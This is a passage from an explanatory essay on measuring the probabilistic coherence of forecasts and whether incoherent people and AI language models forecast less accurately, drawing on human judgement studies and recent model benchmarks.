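Hess and Levine give an approximation for complements that shows where the extra weight comes from: the squared residual divided by (1 − x + y)(1 + x − y). The divisor is 0.99 for the first pair of complements but only 0.23 for the second. (The approximation is best for small residuals. It gives 0.044 for the second pair instead of 0.057.)

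The market-maker measure works well when the difference between 1% and 5% matters, as it does for forecasts of disasters. Paleka and colleagues also like its common unit, which lets them add up the profits from different kinds of check. But the measure can overweight careless answers near 0% and 100%. They count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. By this standard, giving 99% for an event and 0% for its complement fails, although the sum is off by only one point, while giving 50% and 59% passes with a sum that is off by nine.

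Their frequentist measure asks instead how surprising the residual would be if the forecaster were coherent but noisy. It imagines someone who estimates each probability by running a separate set of n simulations and counting how often the event happens. Such an estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For complements, the measure is approximately

|x + y − 1| / √(x(1 − x) + y(1 − y)),

with a small constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and count a check as failed if the residual is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero, which means a score above 0.129. The election forecasts fail at about 3.6 standard deviations. The 400 is a choice about how strict to be, though, and not an estimate of how noisy any real forecaster is. Someone who imagines only ten elections per question would often fail without having any systematic tendency to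 contradict themselves.

Confidence can also distort comparisons between forecasters. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that a system whose answers are mostly near 0 or 1 has little room for large coherence errors on the ordinary probability scale, so it can look more coherent than a less confident system. They therefore repeat their comparison of two AI systems using only the pairs for which both systems gave the original statement similar probabilities.

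None of these measures shows how badly calibrated someone is. In one of Kato's examples, a forecaster always knows whether an event will happen and gives it 100% or 0% accordingly, but always gives 50% to its complement. If the event happens half the time, the answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, yet the two probabilities in every pair add up to 50 points more or less than 100%.

### Faults in the test

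A coherent forecaster can fail a check if the tester has the logic wrong. The election check assumes that A and B can't both win. If they could, 40%, 35% and 60% would be coherent, with a 15% chance that both win. Kato warns that if a relation is entered wrongly, even a statistically valid test will refute the wrong thing. It is safer to assume too few restrictions than too many, because leaving one out may hide incoherence but can't make coherent forecasts fail the check.

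Negations cause a similar problem. "A wins on 3 November" and "A loses on 3 November" are both false if the election is postponed, so they aren't complements, and a forecaster can coherently give them 55% and 40%. A total above 100% would still be incoherent, because they can't both be true. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to write related questions from existing ones, including the detailed rules for deciding the answers. They then used another language model call to reject sets that didn't have the intended logical structure, such as a "negation" whose rules weren't the opposite of the original's.

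Even a correct negation can be confusing. Li and colleagues asked whether a label applied to a piece of text, and one of their labels was "contradiction", so "the label is not contradiction" is close to a double negative. They repeated the analysis without such labels. They also described the same event both as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", where X, Y and Z were the only possible labels. If a forecaster is coherent with one description but not the other, the wording is a likely cause.

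Conditional questions need special treatment because some never resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives A a 40% chance of winning, high turnout a 50% chance if A wins, and both happening a 20% chance. These forecasts are coherent, since 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. But if the tester counts the conditional question as "no" when A loses, it becomes the same question as "A wins and turnout is high", and the 50% seems to contradict the 20%. Paleka and colleagues avoid this by recording a third result, "none", when the condition isn't met. This result scores zero.

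Forecasters can misread conditional questions too. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked language models what share of batteries would keep their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. On one item, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, while its answers to the component questions implied 60.5%. The 67.35% was exactly the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, which answers a different question. The mismatch was a real error, and the tester could tell from the numbers which error the model had made.

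Rounding is easier to deal with because its effect is bounded. A coherent forecaster who believes 40.4%, 35.4% and 75.8% will report 40%, 35% and 76%, so the first two forecasts add up to 1 point less than the third. Rounding changes each forecast by at most half a unit in the last reported digit, so it can't create a sure profit of more than half a unit per dollar staked. For whole percentages this limit is 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places to reduce it to 0.00005.

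The forecaster may also have changed their mind between answers. Asking the earlier questions again would show whether the forecasts still conflict.

### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

People and language models often give different answers to the same question without learning anything new. Li and colleagues ask every question twice to estimate how much incoherence this could cause. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability that A wins at 40% the first time and 44% the second, and the probability that A doesn't win at 62% and then 60%. The two probabilities add up to 102% the first time and 104% the second.

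The difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as one sum does, so dividing the 2-point change by √2 gives an estimate of 1.4 points for the typical miss that repeat noise alone would cause. A single pair gives only a rough estimate, so Li and colleagues average over many pairs.

Potash asked some items in three wordings, because repeating an identical question doesn't show how answers vary with wording. The wordings began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". One item concerned whether a textile plant would close. The model gave the probability of closure directly. It also gave, in separate answers, the probability that a newspaper reporting on the plant was careful, the probability of closure if the newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure if it was careless. Together, the separate answers imply an overall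 probability of closure, which should match the direct answer.

Potash measures the residual in log odds, where the log odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a direct answer of 60% and an implied probability of 75% give a residual of −0.69. Because log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, Potash first raises probabilities below 1% to 1% and lowers those above 99% to 99%.

The method treats each residual as a persistent part, μ, which is the same for every wording of an item, plus noise that varies with the wording. With n items and three wordings each:

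- The noise variance, σ², is the variance of an item's three residuals, averaged over the items.
- The persistent residual is √(average of r̄² − σ²/3), where r̄ is the mean of an item's three residuals. If the quantity under the root is negative, the persistent residual is zero.

The formula subtracts σ²/3 because averaging three answers leaves some noise. Suppose that on every item, one forecaster's residuals are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and another's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Both have a noise variance of 0.09. The first has a persistent residual of zero, and the second has one of √(0.25 − 0.03) = 0.47.

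Averaging over more wordings reduces the noise but leaves μ unchanged, so it would help the first forecaster but not the second. Potash found a similar contrast between two models that both had an average residual of 0.26. The persistent part was 0.11 for GLM 5.3 and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference is only suggestive.

The persistent part of the incoherence can come from a bias in the same direction on every item or from errors that differ between items. A fixed adjustment could remove a shared bias but not the item-specific errors. Persistence also doesn't prove that the forecaster has contradictory views. Potash's three wordings change only the opening of the question, so a forecaster who misunderstands the rest could misunderstand it the same way each time.

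### How the choice of questions affects the score

Adding events to a test can raise the sure profit per dollar staked but can never lower it, because an opponent can always ignore the new tickets. For the three election forecasts, the sure profit is 5 cents per dollar. It rises to 10 cents if the forecaster also gives 50% to "B does not win". The opponent then buys tickets on "A or B" and "B does not win" for a total of $1.10, sells one on A for 40 cents, and collects a net $1 whoever wins, which is a profit of 30 cents on three $1 tickets.

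A score of 0.05 on three questions and a score of 0.10 on four therefore don't show which of two forecasters is more incoherent. The forecasters need to answer the same questions for their scores to be comparable. The average residual has the opposite problem, because a tester can lower it by adding easy checks.

Tests with the same number of questions may still not be comparable. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events about stock returns. In some sets, four of the events were the separate ways a fifth could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to the fifth's. In the others, the events were spread out and no such equation applied. The linked sets gave a tester more ways to find a contradiction.

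For the same reason, passing means only that these questions didn't reveal a contradiction. Kato calls a score of zero "not refuted", never "calibrated".

### Deciding whether a contradiction is real

Rounding isn't a plausible explanation for the residual in the election forecasts, because even rounding to the nearest 10% could produce at most 10 points. The tester can check the logic by asking for the probability that A and B both win. For any two events, the probabilities of "A" and "B" must add up to the same total as the probabilities of "A or B" and "A and B", whether or not both events can happen. If the forecaster answers 15%, the numbers are consistent and the forecaster understood the question differently from the tester. If the forecaster answers 0%, the numbers are inconsistent.

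Repeating the questions would show whether the conflict lasts. If the residual typically varies by 8 points from one attempt to the next, a single residual of 15 points could easily be chance. An average residual of 15 points over nine independent attempts would be more than five standard errors from zero.

The tester can then show the forecaster all the answers together. If the forecaster points out an outcome that the tester overlooked, the test was flawed. If the forecaster agrees that only one candidate can win and changes a number, that confirms the original forecasts were inconsistent.

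## Whether incoherent people forecast worse

Incoherence by itself guarantees only a slightly worse score. Someone who gives 40% to A, 35% to B and 60% to "A or B wins" has a total Brier score of about 0.7, and can be sure of improving it by only 0.0075 by making these forecasts coherent. If incoherent people forecast much worse than coherent people, the main reason is therefore likely to be that incoherence tends to accompany other problems, such as ignorance or carelessness. Psychologists have looked for such a link since the 1980s. Most early studies didn't find one and most recent studies have, but the recent ones differ in what they count as coherence and in whether their questions involved forecasting at all.

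### Parts that add up to more than the whole

People usually err in the same direction as the election forecaster, giving the parts more total probability than the whole. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported asking Stanford undergraduates about the cause of a randomly chosen American's death. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. The averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

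Tversky and Koehler explained this pattern, which psychologists call subadditivity, with support theory. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A description's support is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of one description against another is its share of their combined support. Splitting a description into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, so the parts usually have more total support than the original description.

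Suppose the election forecaster's support is 40 for A, 35 for B and 50 for "neither wins". If the forecaster considered all three together, the probabilities would be 32%, 28% and 40%, giving 60% for "A or B wins". When asked about A alone, though, the forecaster compares A with "someone other than A". If that vague description has a support of 60, instead of its parts' total of 85, A's probability becomes 40 / (40 + 60) = 40%. Similarly, B's becomes 35% if "someone other than B" has a support of 65 instead of 90. On this account, the 60% is the forecaster's considered opinion, and the 40% for A and 35% for B are too high.

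Other explanations fit too, including sampling models in which people estimate each probability from a few remembered or imagined cases. Subadditivity is so common that its presence does little to identify who forecasts well. It is more useful to test whether people with larger residuals forecast less accurately.

### Studies that found little or no link

Between 1987 and 1994, George Wright, Peter Ayton and other psychologists compared coherence with accuracy on several tasks and found no consistent correlation. In 1994, Wright and three co-authors concluded that a person's coherence might not predict their accuracy.

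Collins and colleagues think this conclusion was premature, partly because the studies were too small. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of 35 people would have only about a 21% chance of finding a statistically significant result, and an 80% chance would require about 190 people. They also object that these studies let positive and negative coherence errors cancel, which can hide a link with accuracy.

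The data from the 1994 study may show a link between coherence and accuracy after all. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) re-examined its data on 35 students who forecast the later rounds of the 1989 World Snooker Championship. The number of winners a student picked correctly correlated at 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39 with three measures of coherence.

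Two of these correlations are hard to interpret because the researchers calculated coherence and accuracy from the same answers. Perfectly accurate probabilities are always coherent, so the two scores can be correlated even if nobody has any skill. When Zhu and colleagues simulated students who answered at random, two of the measures still had correlations of 0.19 and 0.24. For the remaining measure, random answers gave a correlation of zero, and the real students' correlation was 0.39. This is some evidence of a link, though from very few people.

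In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) avoided the problem by using separate questions. They interviewed 133 men at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, 123 of them economists, about the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The interviewer told them that, among men in their 50s without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the disease. Each respondent then estimated the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer and the chance that a man with cancer tests positive.

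By Bayes' rule, the first answer must be half the second, because 2.5% of men have cancer and 5% test positive. A respondent could satisfy this without knowing anything about the test, for example by answering 30% and 60%. Only 24 respondents gave answers in exactly this ratio. Another 36 gave more than a 50% chance of cancer after a positive test, which is impossible if twice as many men test positive as have cancer.

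Berg and colleagues measured accuracy with two other questions, about an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.042, so the consistent respondents were, if anything, slightly less accurate. The two least accurate people in the sample were perfectly consistent. The researchers also did not find that inconsistency affected whether men had taken the test.

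The accuracy score uses the logarithm of the ratio between the answer and the published figure, so an estimate of 0.3% for the lifetime risk of death counts as just as wrong as an estimate of 26%. This could have made consistent respondents look worse, because they tended to answer too low and inconsistent ones too high. But Berg and colleagues tried other ways of measuring the errors and still found no positive link between consistency and accuracy.

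The null result rules out a strong positive link but not a weak one. A rough 95% confidence interval for the survey's correlation runs from −0.22 to 0.13. Berg and colleagues calculate that they had a 97% chance of detecting a correlation of one third. But when Zhu and colleagues simulated the same survey with the Bayesian sampler, one of the sampling models, the true correlation was only 0.086, which a survey of this size would detect 21% of the time.

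The survey also checked each man's coherence only once. One lucky or careless answer could put him in the wrong group, and such errors weaken any measured correlation.

### Poker players and superforecasters

Zhu and colleagues then ran a study designed to detect any link. They recruited 45 people who had never played poker, 37 who had played a little, and 186 members of an online forum for serious players. The participants estimated how often various combinations would appear when a dealer turns up three cards. One set of questions covered three cards of the same suit (about 5% of deals), of two suits (55%) and of three suits (40%). The three estimates should add up to 100%, so they measured incoherence by how far the total was from 100%. Two more sets covered ranks and runs of cards, and another three repeated the questions with coloured balls in an urn.

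The researchers compared each person's coherence on one set with their accuracy on a different set, which gave 30 comparisons in each group. The correlation was significantly positive in 25 comparisons for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and it was never significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the others.

Experience at poker doesn't seem to explain the link. It appeared among people who had never played, and adjusting for how much people had played recently hardly changed it. The experts also did no better with cards than with coloured balls, although nearly all of them noticed the two tasks were alike. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some people consider more cases before answering, because they have more mental capacity or try harder. In their model, someone who imagines one deal per question gives three probabilities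 that add up to 133% on average. Someone who imagines ten deals per question gives more accurate answers, with an average total of 108%.

The same model explains why expertise sometimes makes estimates more accurate but no more coherent. This happens when experts imagine more realistic cases than other people do, but not a larger number of them. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of doctors that found this pattern. It could be common in forecasting, where people often do well because they know more about the subject rather than because they think about it for longer.

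Card probabilities also differ from forecasts because anyone with enough time can calculate them. For evidence about real events, Mellers and colleagues studied superforecasters, the most accurate 2% of participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates answered five problems that required Bayes' rule. On a problem about cracked engine parts, 46% of the superforecasters came within a percentage point of the right answer, compared with 19% of the regular forecasters and 6% of the undergraduates. On a problem about HIV tests, the figures were 78%, 49% and 44%.

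Superforecasters who got a problem wrong usually missed by as much as other people who got it wrong. So a larger share of superforecasters knew or applied the rule, but the rest were no better than others at guessing the answer.

These results don't show that coherence made anyone a better forecaster. The researchers had identified the accurate forecasters before testing coherence. By then the superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the regular forecasters had worked alone and received no training in probability. The superforecasters also scored higher on intelligence tests. And solving a textbook problem is different from keeping one's own forecasts consistent, since a person can know Bayes' rule and still give contradictory probabilities in a hurry.

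### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Another way to look for a link is to average many people's forecasts, giving more weight to people whose forecasts are more coherent. If incoherent people knew as much as everyone else, this coherence weighting shouldn't make the average more accurate.

A common formula gives each person the weight

w = e^(−βι),

where ι is the straight-line distance from the person's forecasts to the nearest coherent set. A perfectly coherent person gets a weight of 1. The number β controls how quickly the weight falls as incoherence rises, and β = 0 gives everyone equal weight.

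Suppose one forecaster gives the usual 40% to A, 35% to B and 60% to "A or B wins", for which ι is 0.087. Another gives 20%, 30% and 50%, which is coherent. Collins and colleagues first replace each person's forecasts with the nearest coherent set, which changes the first person's forecast for A to 35%. With β = 10, the first person's weight is e^(−0.87) = 0.42 and the second's is 1, so the combined forecast for A is (0.42 × 35% + 1 × 20%) / 1.42 = 24.4%.

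| β | Weight of the incoherent forecaster | Combined forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 27.2% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 24.4% |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 20.0% |

If the polls support 40% for A, weighting has moved the combined forecast in the wrong direction. Weighting helps only if coherent people are better informed on average.

Several teams have found that accounting for incoherence helps when combining people's forecasts. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) presents a way to combine forecasts from people who contradict themselves or skip questions. According to Collins and colleagues, the method improved group forecasts about sports and the economy.

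The largest test used nearly half a million probabilities that about 16,000 people gave for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) compared weighted and unweighted versions of a method that makes forecasts coherent, and the weighted versions were significantly more accurate. Making forecasts coherent improves them even if incoherent people know just as much as others, so comparing two versions that both do this isolates the effect of weighting. Mellers and colleagues report that weighting schemes have cut error by more than 30% relative to a simple average, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting from the effect of making the forecasts coherent.

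Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, also found that correction and weighting together improved accuracy more than correction alone, this time on general-knowledge questions. Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, asked some people for probabilities and others for comparisons, such as how many times as likely one event was as another. More coherent people were more accurate, but weighting helped less when the researchers measured coherence on unrelated test questions.

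That last result matters for using coherence as a test of skill, because most of these studies measured coherence on the same answers the researchers were trying to improve. They show that incoherent answers tend to be worse, but not that a person who is incoherent about one subject will forecast badly on another.

### Knowing the answer and knowing the rule

Collins and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by reanalysing two sets of data. One came from Karvetski's experiments, in which 58 undergraduates judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as the first man on the moon. The other came from 2,858 people who were given some probabilities about two species of turtle on an imaginary island and had to work out the others with Bayes' rule.

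From each set of data, the researchers drew random groups of up to 100 people and compared weighted averages with unweighted ones. With the best settings, weighting cut the average error by 21.4% on general knowledge and by 38.0% on the turtles. These figures are probably optimistic, because each is the best result from 3,600 combinations of group size, formula and other settings. Someone choosing the settings in advance should expect a smaller improvement. Most of the improvement came from the first ten or so group members.

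Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. In one of the general-knowledge experiments, students judged the four statements on a topic one after another. In the other, they judged one statement from every topic before returning to any of them. With the statements spread out, groups of 11 or more did better with weighting in all 1,000 random draws. With the statements together, it took groups of 27. (The draws came from only about 30 students in each experiment, so this doesn't mean that the result would be equally reliable with new people.)

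Putting related questions far apart makes coherence harder, which helps distinguish students who know the answer from those who are guessing. A student who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will give 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "Armstrong or Aldrin" however far apart the questions are. A student who is guessing may not remember the earlier answers and will often contradict them. If the questions were next to each other, the guesser could make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing.

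Collins and colleagues call this the diagnostic route from coherence to accuracy, because coherence is a sign that someone knows the answer. On the turtle questions they see a causal route, since people can only get the right answers by following Bayes' rule, or at least reasoning in a way that agrees with it. When testing the causal route, it's better to make the logical relations as clear as possible, so that everyone who understands the rule can use it, while the diagnostic route needs the opposite kind of test.

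The routes also differ in how well coherence on some questions predicts accuracy on others. On general knowledge, weighting people by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped only slightly when the statements were spread out, and hardly at all when they were together, because someone who knows about one topic, such as the moon landing, needn't know about the others. On the turtle questions, both halves of the task depend on the same rule, so coherence on one half was a useful guide to accuracy on the other, though less useful than coherence on the same half.

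An election forecast doesn't fit either route neatly. Nobody knows who will win, so a well-informed forecaster can't be coherent just by remembering the answer. Someone who has studied the polls still has to add 40% and 35%, or at least recall having given those numbers. But they may give steadier answers than someone who invents a number each time, and steadier answers contradict each other less. Collins and colleagues expect both routes to matter in forecasting. The causal route seems more promising for predicting skill on new questions, because probability rules apply to every subject.

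### Coherent people who are wrong

Four of the 2,858 participants in the turtle study answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent because, if both species are equally common and half of each carries a gene, then half of all turtles carry it and half of the carriers belong to each species. But their answers were off by about 25 percentage points on average.

Even a few such people could make a group's forecasts less accurate, because a large β gives nearly all the weight to whoever is perfectly coherent. If one person in 350 answers this way, a group of 25 has a 7% chance of including one, and a group of 100 has a 25% chance. In one version of the task, groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25 for this reason, though they still beat the equally weighted average.

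On general-knowledge questions, people who answered 50% both to a statement and to its negation caused a similar problem. Karvetski's team got better results by leaving the negations out of the coherence score. That change doesn't help with people who are certain of something false, such as a student who gives Aldrin a 100% chance of being the first person on the moon and Armstrong 0%. Such answers are as coherent as an expert's, so weighting strongly by coherence gives them more influence.

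The choice of score makes this risk look smaller than it is. Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule and favours extreme answers on factual questions. Someone who is rightly 70% sure of an answer can cut their expected absolute error by 29% by saying 100% instead, while the best coherence weighting cut error on general knowledge questions by 21.4%.

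This matters because the most coherent students were often the most certain. Collins and colleagues noticed that strong weighting tended to push the combined answer towards 0% or 100%. Under absolute error, the equally weighted group also gains nothing from averaging. If two people give 60% and 100% to a true statement, their average of 80% has an error of 0.20, the same as the average of their separate errors. On the Brier score, their average gets 0.04, while their separate scores average 0.08.

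So part of the 21.4% may reflect confidence more than knowledge, but not all of it can, because Karvetski's team had already found an improvement in the same data using the Brier score. This objection applies less to the 38.0%, because the correct answers to the turtle questions were themselves probabilities, and someone who exaggerated would usually have moved away from them.

### Testing coherence before the forecasts

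The best evidence about individual skill comes from tests that people take separately from their forecasts. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, developed the Coherence Forecasting Scale, a questionnaire that tests whether people can apply rules such as additivity, or the rule that an event must be at least as likely within two years as within one. In three forecasting tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the scale forecast more accurately. The scale also explained more of the differences in accuracy than any other personal or demographic measure the researchers collected.

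People's scores on the scale are fairly stable. Ho (2020) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 between scores on different forms taken a week apart. The scores were also related to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking the first answer that comes to mind, so the scale may partly measure general carefulness.

General ability is the main rival explanation for a link between coherence and accuracy. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, measured people's traits before a geopolitical tournament and found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of students in which intelligence correlated 0.17 with accuracy and 0.28 with coherence. If intelligence were the only connection between coherence and accuracy, their correlation would be about 0.17 × 0.28 = 0.05. This figure is somewhat too low because intelligence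 tests are imperfect, but a much larger correlation would need another explanation.

In *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, Himmelstein and colleagues report that the test, which takes about an hour, explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy across a wide range of events. Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence.

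The test covers much more than probability rules, so the 75% doesn't measure how much coherence matters. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes items that ask for forecasts of future quantities. According to a newsletter post, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. That would make sense for the probability questions in particular, because someone who can't apply the rules is likely to make mistakes on any subject, but forecasting an election well also requires knowing facts about it.

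These tests provide the strongest evidence that probabilistic reasoning is linked to forecasting skill, but they measure whether people can apply the rules when a question calls for it. The election forecaster might pass such a test and still have a residual of 15 points from answering the three questions on different days. It is unclear whether residuals in people's own forecasts predict their accuracy on other questions after controlling for general ability.

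A study could settle this by measuring coherence first and accuracy later. Several hundred people would forecast groups of related real events. Some participants would see the related questions together, and others would see them spread out. The groups should include questions for which answering 50% throughout would be incoherent. The researchers would record each person's residuals before any of the events resolved, then use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of the same people's later forecasts on different subjects. They would also need an intelligence test and a measure of effort, such as time spent on each question.

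The study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.1 that remains after controlling for ability. Even a clear result would be most useful for forecasters without a track record, since Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021) report that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than any other known factor.

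## Whether incoherent AI systems forecast worse

A newly released language model has no track record, and it is hard to give it one quickly. Nobody can score its forecasts about 2035 until 2035, and its developer will have replaced it long before then. The usual substitute is backtesting, or asking the model about events that have already happened. This fails if the model's training data includes the outcomes. A model with a search engine may also find them, even when the search returns only pages dated before the event. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that publishers update old articles and that search rankings can reflect later news. Some questions also have no useful past events to test on, and Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts about pandemics before 2020.

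A coherence test can be run before outcomes are known, and AI systems are convenient to test this way. A system can answer thousands of questions in separate sessions, where it can't see its earlier answers and make the later ones agree with them.

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contradicted themselves on simple forecasting questions, for example about an event and its negation. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found that language models' probability judgements break some of the same rules of probability as people's. Newer systems still do this. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 percentage points (root mean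 square).

There are three questions about whether incoherent AI systems also forecast worse. The first is whether incoherent models are less accurate than coherent ones. The second is whether, within a single model, the answers that contradict each other are less accurate than the rest. The third is whether coherence provides information about forecasting skill that a general test of ability doesn't. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

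### Ten checks on the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues posted the first large comparison in December 2024 and published it in 2025. Developers have since replaced all the models it tested, but its design is still the starting point. The researchers used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the training data of every model ended.

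A language model then turned these questions into logically related groups. Some checks need two events, and pairing events at random can produce absurd questions, such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. To avoid this, a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. The forecasters came from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups, with each question asked separately.

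The table gives the correlation, across forecasters, between incoherence and the Brier score. The measure of incoherence is arbitrage, the guaranteed profit available against an automated market maker. A positive correlation means that more incoherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | What coherent answers must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | X and "not X" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
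| Paraphrase | X gets the same probability in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If X guarantees Y, Y is at least as likely as X | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | X plus Y equals "X or Y" plus "X and Y" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "X and Y" is within the limits set by X and Y | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "X or Y" is within the limits set by X and Y | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "X or Y" equals X plus "Y but not X" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
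| Conditional | X times "Y given X" equals "X and Y" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with a third event | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | X equals the weighted average of "X given Y" and "X given not Y" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest and most popular check, pointed in opposite directions on the two.

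One possible reason is that some checks are easier to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The exceptions are "but", which would require 50% to equal 50% + 50%, and the two conditional checks, which would require 50% to equal 50% × 50%. On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where the correlation for "but" is only 0.20, so this explanation is a guess.

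The sample is also small. If the sixteen forecasters were independent, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.84, and one of −0.36 from about −0.73 to 0.17. Several were versions of the same model, so the real uncertainty is greater. A correlation singled out from a table of twenty because it is high, such as the 0.92, would probably be lower if the study were repeated.

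The researchers excluded forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. They reasoned that including such poor forecasters would make the link between incoherence and inaccuracy look stronger than it is among forecasters anyone would use. One of those excluded was a basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

They also built a benchmark of 3,000 checks on 900 questions about events up to 2028. Nobody yet knows whether the models that do well on it will forecast accurately. One encouraging sign comes from Chandak and colleagues, who made a small model's forecasts more accurate by training it on the outcomes of past events. Andrews notes that this training also reduced the model's contradictions on the benchmark questions, although it didn't reward consistency.

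### Fifteen models forecast stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave newer models a narrower task, which was to forecast an unnamed stock's next-day return from its previous 60 days of returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. They asked each model for the probability of each range and of every combination of two or three ranges, which makes 14 questions. They repeated this for 100 stock-days between August and December 2025.

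Incoherence varied about a hundredfold among the 15 models. An opponent could guarantee a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by incoherence and by Brier score still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

The models' Brier scores are close together. Someone who knew nothing about stocks and gave 25% to each range would be coherent and would score 0.214 on these questions whatever happened. The least accurate model did slightly worse than that. Someone who assumed that returns follow a standard bell curve would expect to score about 0.205. Models therefore do well on this task by applying a sensible distribution consistently, and knowledge of the world can help them only a little. The turtle questions that Collins and colleagues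 analysed are similar in this respect.

Incoherence also directly worsens the Brier score, though only slightly here. If an opponent can guarantee a profit of 20 cents per dollar, at least one of the 14 forecasts must change by 20 percentage points or more to make the set coherent. The nearest coherent set therefore has an average Brier score at least 0.20² / 14 ≈ 0.003 lower, whatever the return turns out to be. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.019, so if the most incoherent model was also the least accurate, its contradictions alone explain at least a seventh of the gap.

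Leaked outcomes could explain some of the correlation too. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began, but several other models have training data from after it. The prompts hid the company's name but gave the dates, so a model might have recalled how the market moved on a particular day. A model that remembered the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, because its probabilities would all be near 0% or 100% and fit the same outcome. Any correlation produced this way wouldn't hold for forecasts of outcomes the models hadn't seen.

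Potash avoided this problem by using invented situations, such as the newspaper reports about the textile plant, which were generated from known probabilities and so had exact answers. Seven models that were current in October 2026 each answered 1,590 prompts. Their mean residuals (the gaps between direct and implied answers) ranged from 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For probabilities near 50%, these gaps are about 2 and 9 percentage points. Models with larger mean residuals also tended to have larger mean errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

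Ranking models by incoherence seems to roughly match ranking them by accuracy, at least on tasks where the answers depend on combining probabilities. The match is weaker on questions where a model can be consistently wrong, for example by repeating a popular myth however the question is worded. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and others that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency under paraphrase on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

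The ranking also fails when a system becomes consistent without gaining knowledge. Yuan and colleagues tried one method that removed every measured contradiction from the GPT-5.1 forecasts but made the Brier score 4% worse. A developer who knows about the test can therefore pass it without improving the forecasts.

### The effect of the prompt

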